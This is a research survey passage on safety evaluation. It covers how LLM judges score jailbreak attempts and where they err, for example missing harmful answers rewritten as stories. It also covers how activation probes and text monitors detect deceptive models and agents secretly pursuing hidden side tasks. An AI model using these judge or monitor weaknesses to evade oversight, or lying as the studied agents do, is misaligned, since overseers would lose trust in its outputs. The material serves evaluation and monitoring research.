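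An instrument that outputs a score needs a threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses three graders on each answer, all based on GPT-5.4-mini. An answer counts as a successful jailbreak only if it scores at least 0.75 for compliance, at least 0.75 for relevance to the request, and at least 0.5 for the share of listed harmful details it contains. Requiring all three reduces false alarms but misses more harm. The reported rate is the share of answers that count as successful jailbreaks.

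A model judging the same output twice can give different verdicts, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between identical runs. They attribute this partly to servers processing requests in varying batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic and changes the verdict in close cases. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no model's overall win rate moved by more than one percentage point.

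### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that gets its definition of harm from the rubric. Where the rubric is vague, the model applies a standard that nobody specified. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges used the same prompt to rate 300 questions about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Gemma-3-27B rated 13% of them safe, and Llama-3.3-70B 81%. On questions about violence and other overt harms, no judge rated more than 8% safe.

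A fine-tuned judge learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, is a version of Llama 2 that takes a description of a harmful behaviour and an answer, and predicts whether the answer is an example of that behaviour. Users can't easily change its definition of harm, but its weights are public and stay fixed.

Neither fine-tuned classifiers nor prompted models are always better judges. Mu compared the fine-tuned HarmBench classifier with five prompted methods on 400 answers that people had labelled. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of the answers, less often than two of the prompted methods, StrongReject (89.5%) and JADES (92.3%). All five prompted methods used the same model, but their F1 scores ranged from 81.2% for JailbreakBench's method, which asks for a single overall verdict, to 92.5% for JADES, which splits the harmful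 request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a prompted GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms than the fine-tuned Llama Guard, but agreed with people less often overall.

When a judgement is split into parts, people may agree less about the parts than about the whole. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a judge that works in stages. It detects refusals, decodes disguised text, scores how far the answer legitimises a harmful act and how far it enables one, and then applies a rule specific to the type of hazard. When nine people labelled the same 40 answers, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimising and 0.63 on enabling. Human labels are therefore a less reliable reference for the component scores than for the final verdict.

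### Grading one answer or comparing two

Except in the studies by Feuer and colleagues and by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, the judges described so far grade one answer at a time, which is called absolute grading. A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same request and picks the safer one or declares a tie. Pairwise verdicts can rank models but can't show how often their answers are harmful, because the safer of two answers may still be harmful.

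Pairwise safety judgements also seem harder. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had three people label each of 2,303 pairs, and 11 judge models agreed with the majority on only 62% to 71% of them. On self-harm, every judge's agreement rate was below 60%.

A judge given a detailed rubric may not follow it. Feuer and colleagues asked judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. In a regression, the five scores left 26% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the prompt also told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the question at hand. A judge that did this would weight the criteria differently across questions, and a regression with fixed weights would count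 some of that variation as unexplained. But such differences in weighting are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 90%.

### What sways a verdict besides the content

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether an apology affects how language models judge safety. They added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a copy of each answer and asked the judge which version was safer. The versions were otherwise identical, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, and Claude 3 Sonnet by 46. Command R preferred the original by 49, while the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral. In a more realistic test, they added the apology to all of one model's answers and compared them with another model's, which moved win rates by up to 15 points. The judges probably learned to associate apologies with safe answers,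 because chatbots usually apologise when they refuse. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the size of the effect may be different for current models.

The order in which answers appear can also affect a judge's verdict. In the same study, swapping the order of two models' answers shifted win rates by up to 29 points, and Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured whichever answer came second. Newer measurements come from judging general quality rather than harmfulness. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows every pair in both orders and measures position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. Across 21 judges, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Frontier and reasoning models had less position bias, but some recent models still show it. In *BayesJudge*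 (2026), the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It picked the second position both times on 794 of them and the first position both times on one.

The cause of position bias isn't settled. Plausibly, the judge slightly favours one position, and this decides the verdict when the answers are close. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias from the win rate, but it can't show which answer was safer when the verdict flipped. Absolute grading has a related problem, because the judge may favour a score for its place in the rubric's list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the list so that every score appears equally often in every position, then combines the results.

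Early studies found that judges favour longer answers, but those answers often contained more information. To separate length from content, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword answers at greater length without changing their meaning. Win rates moved by less than 2.5 points for every judge. When a judge compared an answer directly with its longer copy, the larger effects favoured the shorter original, by up to 25 points. In safety judging, much of the supposed length bias may therefore have been a preference for extra content.

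*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Since the answer is the same in both rankings, its quality can't explain the gap. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

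One proposed cause of self-preference is that models rate predictable text more highly, and text like their own is more predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that it found about equally predictable. If predictability were the whole cause, a ratio measuring self-preference should have fallen to 1. Among the most predictable outputs, it was still 1.48 on coding tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

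Some measured self-preference may not be favouritism. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes about 90% of it to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The bias could also extend to other models from the judge's own family, which matters to developers who use one of their older models to grade a new one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates this family effect by never letting a judge score its own outputs and by adjusting for answer quality. These studies mostly concern judgements of quality, and self-preference in grading harm could be larger or smaller.

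### The same harm in another style

The clearest evidence on safety judging concerns the effect of an answer's style. Eiras and colleagues took 100 answers from a public dataset, half of which a majority of three people had labelled harmful. They had a language model rewrite each answer as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, while keeping the information. New human labels matched the old ones on at least 99% of the rewritten answers. The table gives the share of the 50 harmful answers that each of four fine-tuned judges missed.

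| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Each set of 100 answers included 50 harmful ones, so one harmful answer changes the miss rate by two percentage points, and many of the differences are noise. But the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories, and the total number of answers it flagged fell from 55 to 39. It would therefore make a model that tends to write in a literary style look safer than it is.

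Stories also reduced false alarms for three of the judges, so part of the change reflects greater leniency rather than a weaker ability to tell harmful output from harmless. WildGuard's Youden's J, a measure of that ability, fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, while the HarmBench classifier's fell from 0.66 to 0.50. Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate instead rose on stories, from 12% to 18%.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, suggests why small prompted judges fail in a similar way. Eight judges classified the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish, and the reported compliance rate ranged from 1.0% with Llama-3.1-8B to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b. The rubric describes evasion partly by surface features, such as fiction, roleplay and educational overviews without harmful detail. Some jailbreaks make a model present real harmful detail in those same forms, and the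 small judges seem to classify these answers by their form.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation. A reference judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) counted 26 of the answers obtained through fictional framing as compliant. Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b labelled none of the 26 as compliant, while gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, labelled all 26 as compliant. A proper test of the explanation would require changing the judge's prompt, for example by asking the small models to reason first, and Bin Safi didn't do this.

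On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance but still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the answers. The reference judge called 71.6% of them refusals, so labelling every answer a refusal would have produced nearly as much agreement. Bin Safi proposes publishing the number of answers in each class, which takes no extra work. Here, seeing zero compliant answers and 180 evasive ones would give readers a reason to check some of the evasive answers.

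The larger judges' estimates of compliance were probably too low as well. In small samples from the two sets, people put compliance at 27.1% and 28.2%, while the reference judge put it at 16.5% and 14.9% for the same answers.

### Judges on answers from attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the opposite error, with judges finding far too much harm. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set to four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B) using five methods, including asking directly. They class three of the methods as independent of the judge's verdict. The fourth draws up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps one that a judge flags, and the fifth uses a judge's score to steer its search.

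A fine-tuned judge called StrongREJECT then scored every answer from 0 to 1, and only answers scoring above 0.5 went to human labellers. The labellers rated 6,642 of these from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model had complied, regardless of whether the instructions it gave would work in practice.

Of the answers, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but it reports that ratings become rarer from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.) Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were therefore wrong, even though the labelling rule was broad about what counted as harm.

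The researchers tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of these answers. Half of the answers were harmful, so random guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to plain requests was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-3-27B.

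A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The paper checks this with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. JailJudge's AUROC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and was lowest for the attack guided by a judge's score.

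### What the coin-flip result covers

The paper's main claim is that judges in adversarial safety evaluations are, on average, only slightly better than chance. But StrongREJECT had already flagged every labelled answer, which made the test much harder than ordinary judging.

A judge can be accurate overall and still do little better than chance on the answers another judge has flagged, if the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and that two judges each classify 90% of the harmful answers and 90% of the harmless ones correctly. The first judge flags 90 harmful answers and 90 harmless ones. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes, it flags the same 180 answers, and its accuracy on them is 50%. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, its accuracy on those 180 is 90%.

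The paper's own results show that the judges do share errors. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that the other three judges had all got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

The finding still matters, because attack papers count flagged answers as successes. A second judge of this type therefore adds little information about which successes are real. The finding doesn't show that judges are useless on the full range of answers, and it can't show how much harm they miss, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT did not flag.

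### How repeated sampling builds up false alarms

An attack that tries many times gives the judge many chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would be excellent by the standards of any study here, but over 1,000 harmless answers to the same request, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Over 10,000, a false alarm is almost certain. If one flag is enough to count as success, a single false alarm means the attack is counted as successful even if it never obtained a harmful answer.

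To correct for the judge's wrong flags, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. With a precision of 25%, a reported rate of 80% becomes 20%. In the comparison the paper highlights, the attack that samples many answers had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

This correction can only lower a rate. It removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed harm, which the full correction formula would also require. It is also crude for requests with several flagged answers, since only one of them has to be truly harmful. If flags were right independently of each other, the chance that at least one of N flags is right would be

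1 − (1 − precision)^N

With a precision of 22%, the probability that at least one flagged answer is actually harmful is 22% for one flag, 71% for five and 92% for ten. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. The real gain is probably smaller than calculated, because the judge may make the same error on several answers to one request.

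The paper also finds that human-rated harm doesn't increase as the attacks progress, and suggests that the attacks may be exploiting flaws in the judge. But the StrongREJECT filter removed most refusals at every stage, so the early answers that remained were already fairly harmful. This explanation is simpler, and it is partly accepted in the appendix.

### When several judges agree

Using a panel of judges seems like a natural fix. To test it, *A Coin Flip for Safety* defines a concordance score for each answer. If p is the share of judges that call the answer harmful, the score is

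1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one vote scores only about 0.19. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels, so their agreement did not guarantee that they were right.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with panels because they picked judges with opposing biases. Their best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, although apologies and position still affected it. A majority vote cancels errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share. In the coin-flip study, the filter had selected answers that fool at least one judge, so most of the errors left for the panel were shared.

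### Why other studies find high agreement

The HarmBench classifier appears in three of these studies. Its labels matched human labels on 88% of the answers in Mu's first dataset and 83% of the original answers used by Eiras and colleagues, but agreement was close to chance on the flagged answers.

Part of the reason is that many validation sets include plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because judges also agreed closely with people on a dataset Mu tested that leaves them out. Of its 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, 73 (22%) are harmful, almost the same share as in the coin-flip data. JADES agreed with people on 95.2% of the 330 answers and StrongReject on 93.0%.

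The more important difference is how the answers were chosen. Mu's reported figures imply that StrongReject caught 65 of the 73 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 15 of the 257 harmless ones, for a precision of about 81%. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 24% in a pool where only 2% of answers are harmful, close to the 22% in the coin-flip study. The coin-flip paper doesn't give the share of harmful answers before filtering, but it reports that the vast majority of attack attempts fail. The rarity of harmful answers could therefore account for most of the gap in precision on its own.

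It may not be the only cause. Mu ran StrongReject's rubric on a recent model with 27 billion parameters, while the coin-flip study used a separate fine-tuned scorer with the same name. The attacked models also differed, and answers from the smaller ones were slightly harder to judge. Running JADES and other newer methods on the 6,642 labelled answers would show how much of the problem better judges can solve.

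Timm and colleagues avoided the one-sided sample by labelling both flagged and unflagged answers, 600 in all. Their three graders together agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of them. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including 33% of those in biology. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because the team re-examined only the answers on which people and the graders disagreed, which could only raise the measured agreement. The success rate these graders report is more likely to be too low than too high, at least in a sample where successful attacks are common.

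## Labels read from activations by probes

A judge reads only a model's text, but the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest answer from another. A probe reads the model's activations instead, which may contain information missing from the text. Probes also take little extra compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations by the time it answers. Much of the safety research on probes is about detecting deception.

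### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. Call one of these vectors h. Building a linear probe for deception takes four steps:

1. Run the model on texts labelled deceptive or honest, and record h at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of each answer.
2. Find weights w and a constant b that make w · h + b high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones. The usual method, logistic regression, minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))), where y is 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones.
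3. Score a new text by recording its h at the same place and computing w · h + b.
4. Choose a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, score a set of honest texts and put the threshold just above 99% of the scores.

The language model itself doesn't change. If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 parameters.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe works at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed 2% false positives, but only 18.9% at 1%. The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations rather than Gemini's. It must therefore have relied on clues in the transcripts.

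Thresholds can also shift for reasons unrelated to the property a probe is meant to detect. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to flag harmful and jailbreak prompts, set each threshold at 1% false positives, and changed only the date in the system prompt. Averaged over the first 14 layers, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.6% and 1.3% at every date. The large shifts in the rate were in the 14 deeper layers.

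### When two properties coincide

Suppose h has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the true answer to a question is yes and −1 if it is no. The second is 3 if the model is supposed to answer yes and −3 if it is supposed to answer no. In the training data, the model is always supposed to tell the truth, so h is (1, 3) when the true answer is yes and (−1, −3) when it is no.

Many probes separate these points perfectly, including one with weights (1, 0), which reads only the truth, and one with weights (0, 1), which reads only the prescribed answer. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights. With that penalty, it produces weights in the ratio 1 to 3, because relying mostly on the number with the wider spread separates the points with the smallest weights. With w = (1, 3) and b = 0, a true yes scores 10 and a true no scores −10.

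If someone now tells the model to lie, a question whose true answer is yes gives (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, while one whose true answer is no gives (−1, 3) and scores 8. The probe gets every question wrong, and its AUROC as a truth detector falls from 1 to 0, although the first number still matches the true answer. If the two numbers had equal spread, every lie would score 0 and the AUROC would be 0.5.

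The remedy in this example is to add lies to the training data and label them with the true answer. The second number then no longer predicts the label, so the fitted probe puts all its weight on the first number.

### Where the labels come from

Fitting a probe uses only the activations and the labels, so if two properties would have produced the same labels, the fit can't show which one the probe reads. The source of the labels therefore limits what we can conclude from the probe's output.

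The simplest labels come from lists of true and false statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on such labels in 2023, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these probes fail on changes as simple as negating a statement. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may have learned to detect words that belong together, which usually indicates a true statement unless the statement is negated.

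Other labels come from instructed lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the standard method, in which the model gets the same factual statement twice, once after being told to act as an honest person and once after being told to act as a deceptive one. The researchers discard the last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the statement turns out true. The label records which instruction the model received, and the model may never have told a lie of its own.

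Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often such a label matches actual lying when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, and both instructions are used equally often, labels based on the instruction correctly identify whether the model lied in 77.5% of cases.

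Role plays give the model a character with a reason to lie or to tell the truth. They are closer to real situations than bare instructions are. But the label depends on whether the character is honest within the story, and a probe might learn cues from the story.

The labels closest to the ordinary meaning of lying come from the model's elicited beliefs. Researchers ask a question several times without pressure, and if the answer is always the same, they treat it as the model's belief. They count a contrary answer given under pressure as a lie. The process is slow, and researchers have to repeat it for each model because beliefs differ between models. The method also assumes that a model with no apparent reason to lie says what it believes.

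Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers. But the instruction pair also explained most of the variation on Llama 3.3 70B, at 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but the probes may equally well detect the instruction, since that is what the labels record.

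### Control tasks

Researchers questioned what probes measure long before anyone built one to detect deception. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may therefore reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model represents.

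They addressed this by giving the probe a second task that the model can't have learned. In the real task, the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps that label wherever it occurs. To do well on the control task, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

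Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was slightly more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising arbitrary labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

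*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks. A control task always gives the word "love" the same label, even though it can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for the task therefore only memorises labels, which makes the task little like language. The paper proposes control functions as an alternative. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the criteria based on control tasks and control functions largely agree in practice.

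For deception probes, a bigger problem is that control tasks catch only one kind of error. A "truth" probe that actually detects whether the model is following instructions would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. It would therefore be highly selective despite being misnamed, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. Finding the mislabelling takes test cases in which the model follows instructions but says something false, or the reverse.

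### Truth and the prescribed answer

Jayabahu built such cases with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the correct value and a rival the opposite. The prompt also assigns new letters to the two values on every trial, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. A truth probe fitted only to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted to both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

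The ally-fitted probe had the same problem as the two-number example. When the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a probe to one also fits it to the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. When the model talks to a rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1, and a score of 0.006 for truth is also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A below-chance AUROC for truth from such a probe therefore doesn't show that the truth has been lost.

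Fitting a probe only to truthful contexts doesn't always invert it. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted only to their ally contexts had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even in the models where probes inverted at the end of the network, probes at some earlier layers recovered the truth perfectly. This may be because the prescribed answer becomes the stronger signal as the model prepares to reply, but the experiments don't establish this.

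The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted one about 350. The bit is also written in the prompt, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu made an instructed Gemma-2-9B work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in this version of the game.

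A probe can read a property that the model doesn't use. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it.

Refitting a probe for every condition creates a similar ambiguity. Across 14 system prompts on the same Llama-3.1-8B model, refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Refitting caused the low scores, but a researcher who saw only those scores might have attributed them to the prompts. Moving a probe to a new checkpoint creates the same ambiguity.

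Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the below-chance readings in other papers. The remedy requires labelled lies from the model, which developers may not have if they have never caught it lying.

### Eight probes and a flat-earther

A broader test, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), found the same kind of confusion in probes that other researchers had published. It used 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 personas who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant.

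This definition is debatable because a model playing a flat-earther at the user's request isn't clearly deceiving anyone. A probe that doesn't flag the model's false statement may therefore be classifying deception correctly. The researchers chose the definition because the user sees the same false statement whether or not the model is being deceptive.

When each answer kept its original prompt, most of the probes did well. But the prompt alone gave the label away, since every false answer came with a persona and every true one came without. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers under the persona prompts. They then built three more tests, in each of which truth runs against some other property:

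- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

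The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes (one in two versions) and the researchers' new probe.

| Source of the probe's labels | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
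| Instructions to be honest or "dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or "untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
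| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the true and false answers shared the same persona prompt. The compliance test was the hardest, and only one earlier probe scored above chance on it. That probe scored 0.956, but this is weak evidence of success because it scored far below chance on two of the other tests.

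A truth probe could end up detecting compliance because of how its data is built. In the chat version of the true-and-false data, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a true statement is also the obedient one. The new probe uses similar data but adds questions with system prompts that require the wrong answer. These questions separate truth from obedience, as rival trials do in Jayabahu's game.

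The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed its training data to remove those cues. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. It scored at least 0.900 on all three models with both types of prompt. But at least one misleading cue probably remains unidentified, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the likelihood, persona-belief and compliance tests but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompts.

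### Separate probes for separate kinds of deception

Perhaps we should not expect any single probe to detect white lies, concealment and forgery alike. Natarajan and colleagues argue for choosing probes to match the threat. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, trained a probe on each, and tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. A generic probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

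The last figure overstates how well the chosen probes would do on new data, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset using the same data they report results on. With 16 probes to try, one will often beat the generic probe by luck. The researchers also split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, which means that much of the advantage is real.

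They also generated a dataset for each kind of deception, to see whether someone who knew the threat in advance could pick the right probe. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. That supports specialised probes, but a user who picked the probe named after the threat would often miss the best one. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave scores that were highly correlated with each other, so there are probably fewer than 16 distinct things to detect.

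In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about a software problem before two fatal crashes. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the specialised probe for overt lies correctly did not flag it. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would be another case of a probe following the prescribed answer.

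On the dataset with such cases, the generic probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best specialised probe had 0.697, which is poor for a monitor. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the answers, though these probes may also have used cues specific to each dataset.

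### Training on many kinds of falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained single probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games, pressure to lie and misreported tool results. They labelled a statement as a knowing falsehood if it contradicted something established earlier in the transcript. These labels don't depend on which model is being tested, so the dataset can be reused with other models. Performance was still improving with more data when they reached the full training set.

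The researchers tested four types of probe, from linear ones averaged over several layers to a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers together. In the main test, SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, also has instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they add a question to the transcript asking whether the agent did anything the user hadn't requested. They answer "No" in one copy of the transcript and "Yes" in another, and use the difference between the probe's two scores.

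For comparison, language models read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, and rated how suspicious each step looked. The table gives the share of steps flagged after the agent began its side task, with thresholds set to allow at most 1% or 5% false positives. Each row uses the probe that did best at the 1% threshold.

| Agent | Probe, 1% / 5% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1% / 5% | Claude Haiku 5.5, 1% / 5% |
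|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% / 93.6% | 0% / 77.0% | 0% / 72.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% / 78.9% | 0% / 84.8% | 0% / 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% / 89.2% | 65.1% / 92.0% | 0% / 85.0% |

The zero detection rates at 1% false positives exaggerate the probes' advantage over text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a refusal to grade, or a request blocked by the provider, as the highest suspicion score. If more than 1% of harmless steps get that score, the monitor can't flag anything without exceeding 1% false positives, so its detection rate is zero. At 5% false positives, both text monitors beat the best probe on Nemotron-3 Ultra. GPT-6.1 Sol also narrowly beat the best probe on Kimi K3 at both false-positive rates, so the paper's conclusion that its probes outperformed every text monitor is slightly too strong.

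The probes still did very well for their cost. The open model Kimi K3 is a fairer comparison, because it refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps it graded. In two test environments, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps in Qwen's runs than Kimi K3 did. In the second environment, BashArena, one probe design caught 73%, 66% and 92% of the three agents' side-task steps at a 1% false positive rate, and Haiku caught 35%, 51% and 48%.

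These results also probably don't come from a probe that only detects an instruction. The harmless steps include those that an agent took before starting its side task, when the instruction was already in its prompt. A probe that reacted only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

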